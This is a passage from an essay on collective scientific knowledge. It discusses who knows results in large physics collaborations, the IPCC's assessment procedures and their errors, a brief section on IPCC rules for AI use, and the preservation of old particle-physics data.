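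A member can fall short of knowing a collaboration's claim in two ways. In the Higgs case, members presumably believe the claim but lack some of the grounds for it. Hardwig left his readers to decide whether such members know the claim vicariously or only as a community. In stranger cases, no member believes the claim. LSE's *Who Knows?* describes a physicist who defends an interpretation of string theory and a mathematician who proves that parallel universes exist if that interpretation is correct. They never discuss their work, but each sends a result to the same assistant, who completes a pre-written draft and publishes it without understanding either result. The essay concludes that the team knows parallel universes exist, although none of the three does.

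### Only people know

Many philosophers would reject that conclusion. Pritchard (2022), in *Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge*, accepts that other people can help someone know something, and even that other people's thinking can be part of how that person knows it. But he puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that some knowledge belongs only to the group. The main argument for his side is simplicity. We can describe everything ATLAS did in 2012 by describing what its members believed, said and built, so "ATLAS knows" looks like convenient shorthand.

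It is hard to say what "the collaboration knows" is shorthand for, but it can't simply mean that all the members know. In the story of the emperor's new clothes, every onlooker knows that the emperor is naked, but nobody says so and the crowd carries on as if he were dressed. Jhun (2025), in a review of Alexander Bird's book *Knowing Science*, explains that in this case everyone knows but the group does not. A collaboration could be in the same position if every member privately doubted a calibration and assumed that the others were satisfied with it.

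An individualist can answer that the members also have to share what they know, which means saying more about the members but doesn't require a group mind. *Nonreductive Group Knowledge Revisited* takes a middle position, holding that some group knowledge is more than the sum of what the members know, but that a group's knowledge cannot change unless something about its members also changes.

### Letting a claim stand

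The philosopher Margaret Gilbert explains group belief through joint commitment. Members of a group jointly commit to a claim when they openly let it stand as the group's position. Each then owes it to the others not to contradict the claim when speaking for the group, and no member can cancel the commitment alone. On this account, Rolin writes in *Science as collective knowledge*, members' own beliefs are neither necessary nor sufficient for the group's belief. Suppose the same seven physicists sit on a statistics committee and a canteen committee, and all think the coffee is too weak. The canteen committee may have adopted that view while the statistics committee has no view on coffee.

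The ATLAS publication procedure looks designed to produce joint commitments, since members who see a draft and don't object let the paper stand. But it is not always clear what a collaboration's members have committed themselves to. When LIGO and Virgo members voted unanimously in 2011 that the Big Dog paper was good enough to publish, they all knew the signal might be a secret test. They agreed on a paper announcing evidence for a gravitational wave, though many presumably did not believe there had been one.

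Jennifer Lackey objects that a joint commitment may not be a belief. On Gilbert's account, if the directors of a tobacco company agree, for the sake of profit, to let "smoking is safe" stand as the company's position, the company believes it. The company would then be sincere when it told customers that smoking is safe, but most people would say it was lying. Brad Wray says that such groups accept claims rather than believe them, because they can adopt claims to suit their goals.

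A group's commitment to a claim also gives it no grounds for believing the claim. Rolin therefore adds a duty to defend or revise the claim if someone challenges it with good reasons. The BICEP2 collaboration committed to r = 0.20 but could not answer the challenge about dust, so on this view it had lost its justification even before Planck's data showed how large the problem was. Wray thinks that only organised research teams can know things collectively, while Rolin extends collective knowledge to whole scientific communities, which depend on shared assumptions that any member may have to defend.

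### Knowledge in the library

On Alexander Bird's account, "social knowing" doesn't require agreement among members, and a group can know something that nobody has in mind. His best-known example is Dr N, who publishes a discovery in a neglected field. Years later, Dr N, the referees and the paper's few readers have all died or forgotten it. Then Professor O, who needs the result for other research, finds it through an index, and it becomes widely known. Bird says science knew the result throughout, because otherwise scientific knowledge would have disappeared when the last reader forgot the paper and come back when O did a search.

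On this account a group knows something if it has a structure that does for it roughly what perception, memory and reasoning do for a person. The group produces claims, has procedures such as peer review whose function is to make the claims true, and keeps the claims available for further work. Not every collection of people qualifies. Bird, in *When is There a Group that Knows?*, draws on the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who thought a division of labour binds people together by making them depend on one another. The members of ATLAS clearly depend on one another in this way.

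Lackey makes three objections. First, a person who knows something can reasonably act on it, but no scientist would have acted on Dr N's result during the years it was forgotten. The community might even have paid for an experiment to find out what it supposedly knew. Second, suppose every living expert has seen strong but misleading evidence against the result. A person in that situation would no longer know it, but the paper is still in the library, so Bird seems committed to saying that the community knows something every expert has good reason to deny. Third, Lackey thinks Bird confuses knowing with being in a position to know. Someone who has a telephone number in a forgotten address book does not know the number, although they could look it up.

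Bird's defenders can answer the objection about counter-evidence by defining availability more strictly, so that a result is not available for use if experts would reject the paper on finding it. They can also say that the members are merely in a position to know the result, and that this is because the community already knows it, but that reply will not persuade anyone who doubts that communities know things.

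Before unblinding in the muon experiment, the analysts had their measurement in clock ticks, and two outsiders had the secret length of a tick. Yet it would be odd to say that the collaboration, even together with the two outsiders, already knew the result. Bird does not have to say they did, because locks and envelopes had made the information unavailable and nobody had combined it. But Bird's view then depends heavily on what counts as available. A paper in a good index is easy to find for someone who knows what to look for, but may be almost impossible for anyone else to find.

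Lackey does not think group knowledge is just the sum of what members know. On her account, roughly, a group justifiedly believes a claim if enough of the members with authority over the matter justifiedly believe it, if their grounds fit together, and if the evidence would still support the claim once everyone had disclosed and discussed what they knew. Under this last condition, a collaboration's belief is unjustified if one technician knows about a loose cable, however good the spokesperson's reasons are. *Justified Group Belief, Group Knowledge and Being in a Position to Know* argues that Lackey asks too much of members and offers a case in which a group supposedly knows something that no member believes.

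### Fixing a ship's position

Cognitive scientists came to the question by a different route. In distributed cognition, several people, or people and instruments, together carry out a task such as measuring or reasoning. Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, studied the navigation team of a US Navy ship he calls the *Palau*. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describe how up to ten people fixed the ship's position as it passed through San Diego harbour, usually every three minutes:

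1. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks and read their compass bearings from an instrument called an alidade.
2. They report the bearings by intercom to a recorder, who logs them and repeats them aloud.
3. A plotter draws a line on the chart for each bearing. The ship is where the lines cross.
4. Another sailor measures the depth of the water, and the supervisors compare the position with radar and other readings.

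Giere (2002), in *Distributed Cognition in Epistemic Cultures*, notes that a sailor with an alidade can measure a bearing to within one degree, while a sailor using only their eyes would do well to get within five. For a landmark a kilometre away, the alidade reduces the error from 87 metres to 17, and this better accuracy belongs to the sailor and the instrument together.

Two bearing lines would be enough to fix the ship's position. The third is a check, because the three lines form a small triangle that grows if one bearing is wrong. In *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins found that navigation teams made surprisingly many errors but caught nearly all of them. The sailor taking a bearing can read out three digits without thinking about direction, but the plotter has to think about direction and so notices a bearing that makes no sense.

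Nobody on the *Palau* was aware of everything the team was doing at any given moment. But Seifert and Hutchins note that navigators begin by taking bearings and move up to plotting, so the people who receive the data have usually done the job that produced them. In Wagenknecht's terms, their dependence is translucent. By contrast, a photon analyst on ATLAS has usually not designed a calorimeter and could not. The *Palau* example therefore shows that a team can divide up a piece of reasoning, but not that the result is beyond any one person. An experienced navigator could redo every step, though too slowly to steer the ship safely, and at least one person knows the ship's position once the plotter has drawn the lines.

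A breakdown provides better evidence of knowledge that belongs to the group. A ship lost an important piece of navigational equipment while entering harbour, and the team had to find a new way to divide the extra work. Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, reports that after some chaos the members settled into a stable and efficient division of labour. Part of it arose unplanned, as each person adjusted to the others' actions. He concludes that the organisation discovered the solution before any of its members did.

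"Discovered" may be too strong a word. People crossing a lawn can wear a path along the shortest route, but we wouldn't normally say that the crowd knows geometry. The team had a good arrangement before anyone could describe it, which is closer to having a skill than to knowing that something is true. *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* argues more generally that we have no reason to suppose a group is thinking just because its members solve a problem together.

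Hutchins shows that a group's abilities depend on how it is organised as well as who is in it. In his computer simulations of communicating groups, more communication did not always improve performance. This fits the discovery of the Higgs boson, where the agreement between ATLAS and CMS was stronger evidence because they had mostly kept their results from each other.

### Is the experiment the knower?

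Karin Knorr Cetina, whose fieldwork at CERN began in the 1980s, goes further. She argues that in particle physics the experiment, meaning the detector as well as the people, replaces the individual as the one who knows. In *How Superorganisms Change*, she compares the experiment to a colony of bees or termites, in which the work gets done without central command. Physicists learn what to do next from the needs of the detector and from a constant exchange of status reports, plots and talks. In *Epistemic Cultures*, which Giere quotes, she writes that these reports give experiments "a sort of consciousness". She admits that the comparison with insects has limits, since physicists, unlike honey-bees, can leave for another job.

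Giere accepts most of this description but not the conclusion. Suppose 100 people are operating the LHC and ATLAS to collect data on the mass of the Higgs boson. Neither the people nor the machines could do this alone, so the ability belongs to the whole system. But it doesn't follow that the system knows the mass. He thinks Knorr Cetina assumes that any knowledge people produce must have a knower, and that she chooses the experiment because no individual fits. He would rather say "this experiment has shown that the mass is 125 GeV". The scientists draw that conclusion and come to know it in the ordinary way, and the rest of us learn it from them.

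Giere thinks there may be no fact of the matter about which description is correct, only more and less useful ways of talking. Vaesen, in *Giere's (in)appropriation of distributed cognition*, complains that Giere has kept too much of the old picture of a single thinker. Uygun Tunç (2021), in *The subject of knowledge in collaborative science*, has the opposite worry. She thinks that believing in a collective knower is extravagant and brings little benefit, but that doing without a knower cuts knowledge off from the people who are supposed to have it. Her solution is to say that a collaboration produces knowledge together, while its individual members possess it.

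On this account, members need more than a colleague's word to know a result, because the account is meant to explain expert knowledge and not just hearsay. An earlier version, *Collective scientific knowledge without a collective subject*, requires that both the research and the criticism that members divide among themselves be reliable. The OPERA collaboration had met neither condition in September 2011. ATLAS plausibly met both in July 2012, so members who understood the result could know it without having checked the photon energies themselves.

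De Ridder argues in *Epistemic dependence and collective scientific knowledge* that in such cases the knowledge is collective, because scientists can depend on one another so heavily that only a group can meet the justification condition for knowledge. The analysts need the calibration group's grounds, and the calibration group needs the detector experts' grounds, so no member's own grounds are sufficient. A critic can reply, as Adler and Fricker did to Hardwig, that a member also has evidence about the people involved, which may be enough.

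The disagreement is about whether people must have the grounds for what they know, or need only have come to believe it through a reliable process. Uygun Tunç keeps the individual as the knower, but must then accept that two members with the same training, belief and information could differ in what they know, because one belongs to a collaboration with reliable internal criticism and the other does not. Miller drew much the same conclusion from the two newspaper readers.

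### Knowing without understanding

Knowledge passes fairly easily from one person to another. A physicist can know that the photon energies are right to within half a percent because a reliable colleague says so. Understanding is harder to pass on. A new student who is told that the first layer of the ATLAS calorimeter is finely divided to tell apart the two photons from a neutral pion's decay knows the reason for the design, but may not understand it well enough to say what would happen at higher energies.

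The formula for the mass of a photon pair gives the answer. If a pion of energy E and mass m splits its energy equally between two photons, each has energy E/2. For small angles, 1 − cos θ is about θ²/2, so

m² = 2(E/2)²(1 − cos θ) ≈ E²θ²/4, which gives θ ≈ 2m/E

The pion's mass is 0.135 GeV. At 40 GeV the angle between the photons is 0.00675 radians, and they are about 10 millimetres apart when they reach a calorimeter 1.5 metres away. At 80 GeV they are 5 millimetres apart, so they are harder to separate. A student who can work this out has some understanding of the design. Nobody could have given them that understanding in a single sentence, although a teacher could have led them through the steps.

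If a collaboration can know things at all, it may know far more than anyone in it understands. Whether it can also understand more is less clear. ATLAS can answer almost any question about what would happen if some part of the detector were different by finding the right specialist, though no member could answer them all. But each answer comes from a person who understands that part, and someone still has to see how the answers fit together. *Do Scientific Communities Understand?* treats talk of a community's understanding as a useful fiction, a loose way of describing how the community helps its members to understand. This seems right for problems that cross specialties, like a correction that fails only for the rare collisions one analysis needs. It is hard to see in what sense the collaboration understands such a problem until one person, or a few people talking together, understand both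 sides of it.

The difference may also explain why second-hand expertise can feel unsatisfactory. Lackey argues that experts should not assert things in their field that they know only second-hand, because people expect experts to be able to explain what they assert. Bird and Hills, in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*, reply that the division of labour makes such assertions frequent and inevitable. When the two spokespersons presented the Higgs results in July 2012, much of what they said about calibration or simulation must have been second-hand. Under Lackey's rule, they would have had to leave it out or have many specialists present it.

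### Publishing without believing

Dang and Bright (2021), in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*, argue that scientists don't have to believe what they publish. Their argument covers claims that scientists make to other scientists, not advice to governments or the public.

Their main example is the physicist William Henry Bragg, who argued from 1907 to 1912 that X-rays and gamma rays consist of material particles, each a positive and a negative charge bound together. Most physicists thought the rays were pulses in the ether, and Bragg knew that Charles Barkla's experiments supported this view. In 1908 he wrote in *Nature* of an "experimental proof of the material nature" of gamma rays, but two years later he wrote to Arnold Sommerfeld that his theory was only the best model available. In 1912 physicists diffracted X-rays through crystals,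 which showed that they were waves. Bragg's claim was false, the total evidence was against it, and he does not seem to have fully believed it. But the argument helped physicists discover that the energy of the rays mattered, because Bragg had used higher-energy X-rays than Barkla and their results conflicted.

Dang and Bright infer that science needs people to defend rival ideas, most of which will turn out to be wrong. Scientists who know how often new claims fail should often doubt their own, and it would be perverse to make them either deceive themselves or stay silent. Dang and Bright therefore propose a weaker rule, under which scientists may publish a conclusion if their own properly conducted study and the literature their field expects them to consult would justify believing it, leaving all other evidence aside.

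By this rule, CDF could properly publish its W boson mass even if its members suspected, given the earlier measurements, that something was wrong. The 15 or so OPERA members who refused to sign the first neutrino paper could still object that the checks were incomplete, but doubting that neutrinos travel faster than light didn't by itself require them to refuse. Habgood-Coote's scheme, by contrast, requires a paper's writers to believe its claims.

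The rule suits Bragg better than it suits a large collaboration. Barkla could test Bragg's claims with modest equipment, but hardly anyone can repeat an ATLAS measurement, so readers are likely to take its papers as settled. Still, if Dang and Bright are even partly right, a signature is poor evidence that the signer believes the result. The 2,932 names on the paper therefore aren't enough to show that ATLAS believes a result because its members do.

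### The analyst who left

Suppose one physicist on ATLAS devised the background estimate for a measurement, and the collaboration reviewed and published it. The physicist then left for a job in finance and has forgotten the details. The paper, the internal notes and the code survive, but no remaining member can explain why the estimate works. In one version, members remember the result and use it. In another, they have forgotten the result too, although a search would find it. The philosophers do not discuss this case, so the verdicts below are inferences from their views. They assume that the result is true and the original work was sound.

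| View | Members remember the result | Nobody remembers it |
|---|---|---|
| Only individuals know | Members with good reason to trust the review know it | Nobody knows it |
| Joint commitment, with Rolin's duty | ATLAS knows it if it can still answer a serious challenge | The same, but an answer is less likely |
| Bird | ATLAS knows it | ATLAS knows it, if members could find it and would rely on it |
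| Lackey | ATLAS knows it if enough of the responsible members have good reasons | ATLAS is only in a position to know it |
| Knorr Cetina | The experiment knows it, as part of its shared discussion | Probably not, because the discussion has stopped |
| Giere | The experiment showed it, and members know it | The experiment showed it, but nobody knows it now |
| De Ridder | Known collectively, if the records can replace the analyst's grounds | Probably not known |
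| Uygun Tunç | Members know it if the research and criticism were reliable | Nobody knows it |

Most of these views allow that someone or something knows the result while members remember it, and they differ mainly over who or what that is. Bird most clearly defends the claim that the collaboration still knows the result after everyone has forgotten it.

The more practical difference appears when somebody questions the result. Suppose a new student notices that the background curve fits badly in one region. On the *Palau*, a colleague who had done the same job could have stepped in. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation* describes how this overlap in knowledge lets a navigation team cope when one part of it fails. On ATLAS there may be no such colleague, and the person best placed to answer works at a bank. On Rolin's view, the collaboration now has to answer the student or give up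 its claim to know. For Lackey, the student's doubt may defeat the justification even if the result is correct. Bird could say that the result remains known for as long as members can properly rely on it, but the student has questioned whether they can.

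## Climate assessment: combining a literature too large for any author

ATLAS can ask its own members how they produced a result, but the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, does no research of its own. Its authors read what thousands of separate groups have published and tell governments what the combined evidence shows.

The IPCC has three working groups, which cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change, and ways to limit it. Each writes a report in every assessment cycle, which usually lasts about seven years. Working Group I's report for the Sixth Assessment, published in August 2021, had 234 authors: 31 coordinating lead authors, 167 lead authors and 36 review editors. Another 517 people contributed material. The report cites more than 14,000 papers, and reviewers sent in 78,007 comments.

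One person reading one of those papers an hour, for 2,000 hours a year, would need seven years. There are about 71 papers for each of the 198 coordinating and lead authors, so specialists can read what their own sections cite but must depend on one another for the rest.

The literature they choose from is much larger. In *Background material*, a briefing for two IPCC workshops, Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues (2026) write that it doubles every five or six years. About as many new studies now appear in a single year as the IPCC assessed in its first four cycles combined. Authors therefore rely increasingly on reviews by other scientists. They also read mostly in English. In the *IPCC WGI AR6 Authors Survey Report* (2023), only 20% of responses indicated that a chapter had assessed literature in other languages.

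### From outline to summary

Governments control the beginning and the end of the process, and scientists do the writing in between. Experts first draft an outline at a scoping meeting, and the Panel, made up of 195 governments, then has to agree to it. Governments, observer organisations and the IPCC's elected scientific leaders nominate authors, usually five or six for each place. The leaders of each working group choose among the nominees and, under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), should aim for a range of scientific views, a balance of regions and of men and women, and a mix of first-time and returning authors.

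Coordinating lead authors run the chapters, and lead authors write the sections. The authors meet four times, for a week each time, and produce a series of drafts.

| Draft | Who reviews it | Comments on Working Group I's report |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-order | The authors themselves | – |
| First-order | Outside experts | 23,462 |
| Second-order, with a first draft of the summary | Experts and governments | 51,387 |
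| Final draft | Governments | 3,158 |

Experts can volunteer as reviewers, subject to screening. The authors have to answer every comment in writing, either accepting it or explaining why they do not. Working Group I had almost 400 comments per author. Review editors, who cannot be authors or reviewers of the same material, check that the authors have properly considered the comments. The IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and answers after governments accept the report.

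Finally, governments meet to approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. The full report, which runs to 2,000 pages or more, is too long for this, so they only "accept" it as comprehensive, objective and balanced. Coordinating lead authors advise on whether each line of the summary still matches the chapters. Governments try to decide by consensus, so a few of them can hold up a sentence or get it removed. In 2014, for example, they took graphs comparing the emissions of richer and poorer countries out of Working Group III's summary, but the graphs stayed in the full report.

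Authors may also change the chapters to match the approved summary, a practice that Skea and colleagues call "trickle-back". The rules allow only changes needed for consistency, and authors have to list them in writing. These limits matter because the summary is supposed to follow from the chapters.

### Confidence and likelihood

Hundreds of authors have to mean the same thing by "likely", so they use a fixed vocabulary with one scale for confidence and another for likelihood. This vocabulary is much like the simplified languages that Galison found in physics.

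The five levels of confidence are very low, low, medium, high and very high. To choose a level, authors judge the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement in the literature as low, medium or high. More evidence and more agreement both raise confidence, but there is no formula, so two teams could both find medium evidence and high agreement and still choose different levels. Evidence is generally most robust when several independent lines of good work support the same conclusion, so ten papers that analyse one set of temperature records should count for less than ten with separate records.

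Authors use the likelihood scale when they can put a probability on a finding:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

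The terms overlap, so something described as "likely" could be almost certain, though authors would then normally choose a stronger word. When they give a "very likely range" for a number, they mean the range has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

"Very likely" expresses the probability that a claim is true, which a p-value in particle physics does not. This probability often rests on the authors' judgement, so they can attach a confidence level to it. "Very likely (medium confidence)" means roughly that they put the probability at 90% or more but think the grounds for that figure are only moderately good.

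### How much warming from doubled carbon dioxide?

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is how much the Earth's surface would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled from its pre-industrial level and stayed there. An American committee estimated it at 1.5 to 4.5°C in 1979, and the IPCC gave the same range in 2013. For the Sixth Assessment, Working Group I combined four lines of evidence.

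The first starts from physical processes. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.93 watts of heating per square metre. As the planet warms, it loses more heat to space, by about 1.16 watts per square metre for each degree. The warming stops when the two balance:

3.93 / 1.16 ≈ 3.4°C

The 1.16 combines the work of several specialties. Without feedbacks, the extra heat loss would be 3.22 watts. Changes in water vapour and in how temperature falls with height reduce this by 1.30, clouds by 0.42, and shrinking snow and ice, which reflect sunlight, by 0.35. Minor feedbacks add back 0.01. The cloud figure is the least certain.

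The true heat loss could plausibly be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.81 watts per degree. This range is symmetrical around 1.16, but the resulting warming is not:

3.93 / 1.81 ≈ 2.2°C and 3.93 / 0.51 ≈ 7.7°C

This is why scientists have found it so hard to rule out high values.

The second line of evidence is the warming so far. Between the late nineteenth century and 2006–2019, the surface warmed by about 1.03°C while heating rose by 2.20 watts per square metre. The planet was still absorbing 0.59 of this, mostly in the oceans. The extra heat loss per degree was therefore (2.20 − 0.59)/1.03, or about 1.56 watts, which gives a sensitivity of 3.93/1.56 ≈ 2.5°C. The authors thought this was probably too low, because the oceans had warmed in a pattern that favoured reflective clouds and might not last. Adjusting for the pattern raised the estimate to about 3.5°C.

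For the third line, scientists reconstruct past climates from ice cores, sediments and other traces. At the peak of the last ice age, for example, the world was 5 to 7°C colder, with much less carbon dioxide in the air. Such evidence suggests that the sensitivity is probably below 4.5°C. The fourth line uses differences among climate models. Models with different sensitivities also differ in measurable ways, such as in recent warming, so scientists can give more weight to the sensitivities of models that match the measurements.

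The authors' best estimate was 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. They had high confidence in all these figures except the 5°C limit, in which they had medium confidence.

Combining lines of evidence can narrow a range a great deal. Suppose the sensitivity is initially as likely as not to be above some value, and either of two lines alone would reduce that probability to 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If the lines are independent, together they reduce the odds to 1 to 81, or about 1.2%. If both contain the same mistake, the second adds nothing and the probability should stay at 10%. All four lines depend on climate models to some extent, so they are not fully independent, but the authors thought it improbable that they were all biased in the same direction. Earlier reports had treated the spread of sensitivities among models as evidence in its own right,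 and the authors stopped doing so.

A reader can trace the statement to its sources. Paragraph A.4.4 of the summary refers to sections 7.4 and 7.5 of the full report, and section 7.5 discusses each line of evidence, citing the papers, and then combines them. The reader can redo the divisions above, but not the step from four lines of evidence to "medium confidence", because it rests on the authors' judgement. The published comments and answers show only part of how they argued about it.

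### The glaciers that would vanish by 2035

Working Group II's 2007 report said that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. It cited a 2005 report by the environmental group WWF, which had taken the date from a 1999 magazine interview with a glacier scientist. A 1996 study had given a similar-looking date, 2350, for a large loss of glaciers outside the polar regions.

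The passage also said that the glaciers' area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035. These were the 1996 study's figures for all glaciers outside the polar regions. The same section of the IPCC report put the area of Himalayan glaciers at three million hectares, which is 30,000 square kilometres. Anyone who converted the units could have seen that the figures conflicted, even without knowing anything about ice. Glacier specialists later calculated in *Science* that the 2035 date would require ice loss 25 times as fast as in recent decades.

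Reviewers raised doubts about the passage. One pointed to research suggesting that some glaciers in the Karakoram range were growing, and the Japanese government questioned the basis for the claim. The authors left it in, and the review editors did not make them address the comments properly. The glacier experts in Working Group I worked on a different volume. The claim did not appear in the Summary for Policymakers, so governments never went through it line by line. The IPCC acknowledged the error in January 2010, after outside scientists and journalists drew attention to it.

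The UN and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. Its committee reported in August 2010 that the process had been successful overall. But it wanted review editors to make sure that authors dealt with reviewers' comments, and it called for tighter rules on sources that had not been peer reviewed. It also criticised Working Group II for expressing high confidence in statements that had little evidence.

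In 2011 the Panel created an executive committee that can act between its sessions, and adopted a conflict-of-interest policy and a protocol for correcting errors. The IPCC (2011) also revised its rules on reviewing reports and approving summaries. Authors may still use reports from bodies like WWF, but they must assess the quality of such sources, and the rules now generally exclude magazines and newspapers. These changes would have made the glacier error easier to catch and much quicker to correct, but they could not guarantee that anyone would do a check such as converting hectares to square kilometres.

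### Does consensus hide the extremes?

The glacier claim was too alarming, but critics more often accuse the IPCC of being too cautious. In 2013 the historian Naomi Oreskes and three colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama", because they value restraint and fear looking alarmist. A group that has to agree may also leave out what its members understand least, which may include the worst outcomes.

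Sea level is the standard example. The 2007 report projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s but left out any future acceleration of ice flow into the sea, because the authors thought the literature gave no basis for a number. They said so in the summary, but a reader who took only the range would still have been misled, since the missing process could realistically only raise the upper end.

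Defenders of the IPCC can reply that its procedures require authors to report well-supported minority views, and that it has changed how it presents extremes. In 2021, Working Group I gave a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 under very high emissions. It added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out, because scientists understand ice sheets poorly. A planner building a sea wall needs the higher figure even though the evidence for it is weak. This is a good reply on sea level, but it depends on authors remembering to ask what their ranges leave out.

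### Judging work they did not produce

A reviewer at ATLAS can ask a colleague to rerun an analysis or hand over the code, and can often delay publication until that happens. IPCC authors usually start from a finished paper. They can compare it with other papers and judge its methods, but they cannot make its authors check a calibration. They also know the result before they decide how much weight to give it. But governments nominate them for their expertise, so they often assess their own field and sometimes their own papers.

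IPCC authors also have the advantage of seeing disagreements among research groups in print, whereas a collaboration usually settles its disagreements before it publishes. Responsibility is clearer too. Lead authors are responsible for the content of their chapters, and the report names them chapter by chapter, so an outsider can learn more from it about who is responsible for what than from an alphabetical list of 2,932 physicists.

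### The Seventh Assessment and AI

The Seventh Assessment has 664 authors and review editors, who have started drafting without an agreed publication date. Governments disagree about whether all three reports should be ready for the "global stocktake", a formal review of climate action that ends in late 2028. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) lists India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the strongest advocates of finishing some of the reports later. Supporters of a slower schedule argue that the authors, chosen only in August 2025, would otherwise have less than three years to do the work. In October 2026 the Panel failed for the sixth time to agree on a schedule. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four remaining options, under which the last report would appear between September 2028 and July 2029.

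On 4 December 2026, governments agreed a budget for 2027, which lets the work continue, but put off talks on the schedule until a meeting in Singapore in March. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) quotes Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, saying that the work will go on "under very difficult conditions". The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had said that the reports could be ready for the stocktake only if governments agreed on a schedule by the end of 2026.

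The Panel has also moved slowly on AI. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025) records that the Panel approved a workshop on AI and other new methods, which took place in Reading, England, in February 2026. The workshop could only make recommendations. A general review of the IPCC's procedures is also due, but EnviroNews Nigeria's *IPCC wraps up 64th plenary session in Bangkok* reports that the Panel left it for later sessions.

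The clearest rules on AI use so far apply to one publication, a special report on climate change and cities. Its authors may not use AI to write assessment text, draw scientific conclusions, create summaries or develop figures. They may use it for tasks such as searching the literature, translating text and organising data, if they check and document the results. Each chapter team must declare its use of AI, and staff check the drafts. The authors remain fully responsible for the text.

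Skea and colleagues argue that human experts should keep a central role because AI cannot judge the quality of a study or assign confidence levels, and incremental improvements will not change this. Their claim about AI is too strong, since current models can criticise a study's methods in detail. Researchers could test how well models assign confidence levels by comparing their ratings with those of several independent teams of experts.

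The briefing's warning about volume is more convincing. Authors short of time may accept a model's output because there is too much of it to check. If a program sorted 50,000 papers by relevance and misplaced 2% of them, the authors could not identify those 1,000 papers without going through the whole set themselves. But authors who search by hand also miss papers without knowing which ones.

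## What is lost when an experiment ends

Physicists who return to an experiment decades after it closed may find nobody left to ask about it, whereas IPCC authors who find a gap in a paper can often write to the researchers. Repeating the experiment usually costs far too much, so the physicists have to work with what its members left behind.

*Data Preservation in High Energy Physics* (Basaglia, Bellis and colleagues, 2023) counts as data the recorded collisions along with everything people created while planning, running and using an experiment, including meeting minutes and address books. The table lists what someone needs to make a new measurement from old collisions.

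| What the analyst needs | What it is for | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded collisions | The measurement itself | The host laboratory's computing centre |
| Reconstruction software | Turning electronic signals into particles | The collaboration, and laboratories that wrote shared program libraries |
| Calibrations and detector geometry | Correcting energies and positions | Detector groups, in a database |
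| Simulation | Estimating how many real events the detector missed | The collaboration's simulation experts, with event generators from theorists |
| Running conditions | Knowing what was switched on and how many collisions took place | The people who ran the detector, in logbooks and data files |
| Reasons for past choices | Judging which cuts and corrections still make sense | The analysts, in internal notes and in their heads |

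The knowledge in the last row is the hardest to preserve, because much of it is tacit. It also starts to disappear long before an experiment ends. Basaglia and colleagues mention many cases at the LHC in which knowledge about an analysis was lost when the researchers moved on.

### Four levels of preservation

Several large experiments finished between 2007 and 2011, and none had a budget for keeping its data usable. Physicists set up a study group called DPHEP, for Data Preservation in High Energy Physics, which has since become a permanent collaboration based at CERN. The study group defined four levels of preservation. *Status Report of the DPHEP Study Group* (Akopov, Amerio and colleagues, 2012) describes each one.

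| Level | What physicists keep | What it allows | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Extra documentation, such as data tables and internal notes | Understanding and reusing published results | Minimal if they start early |
| 2 | Simplified data, such as the energy and direction of each particle | Teaching and simple analyses, but seldom new research | Experts' time to choose the contents, then little upkeep |
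| 3 | Data in the format analysts use, with the software to read it | New research, if the existing reconstruction and simulated events are good enough | More upkeep, because the software has to keep running |
| 4 | Raw data, with the reconstruction and simulation software | Almost anything the original members could have done | Significant staff, both to prepare and to maintain it |

*Data Preservation and Long Term Analysis in High Energy Physics* (2012) presents the levels of data preservation as complementary, while Basaglia and colleagues treat each level as including the ones below it. The first view seems better, because a collaboration could save all its raw data and code without explaining any of it.

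Most of the cost of preserving an experiment's data is for people, not storage. Basaglia and colleagues estimate that a preservation project takes about 10 person-years, while running and using the experiment took a few thousand. If the experiment took 3,000, preservation adds about 0.3% to the work, and such projects have produced around 10% of the experiments' publications. The estimate understates the work of preservation because it leaves out the time of volunteers, who do most of the long-term work.

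Physicists can keep old software working by freezing it together with the operating system it was written for, or by continuing to adapt it to new systems. Frozen software can still fail when something around it changes. For example, some analyses of public CMS data stopped working because the data servers began to require stronger encryption than the old system could handle. Adapted software keeps up with such changes, but someone has to be able to tell whether its results are still right.

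### Twenty-three aluminium boxes

The best-known data rescue is that of JADE, an experiment that recorded collisions between electrons and positrons at the PETRA accelerator in Hamburg from 1979 to 1986. Its members published their last results in about 1991 and had no plan for keeping the data, according to *Data Preservation in High Energy Physics* (Bethke, 2010). Siegfried Bethke, a former member, helped start the recovery.

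*The JADE Experiment at the PETRA e+e- collider* (2022) describes what happened to the experiment's data, about one terabyte on some 6,500 tapes. In the winter of 1991/92 the host laboratory, DESY, needed the space for its next accelerator. The tapes went into 23 aluminium boxes, so heavy that only a fork-lift could move them, and DESY removed the tapes from its catalogue. By 1995 it wanted the boxes' storage space back, and a year later it decided to retire the mainframe that could read the tapes.

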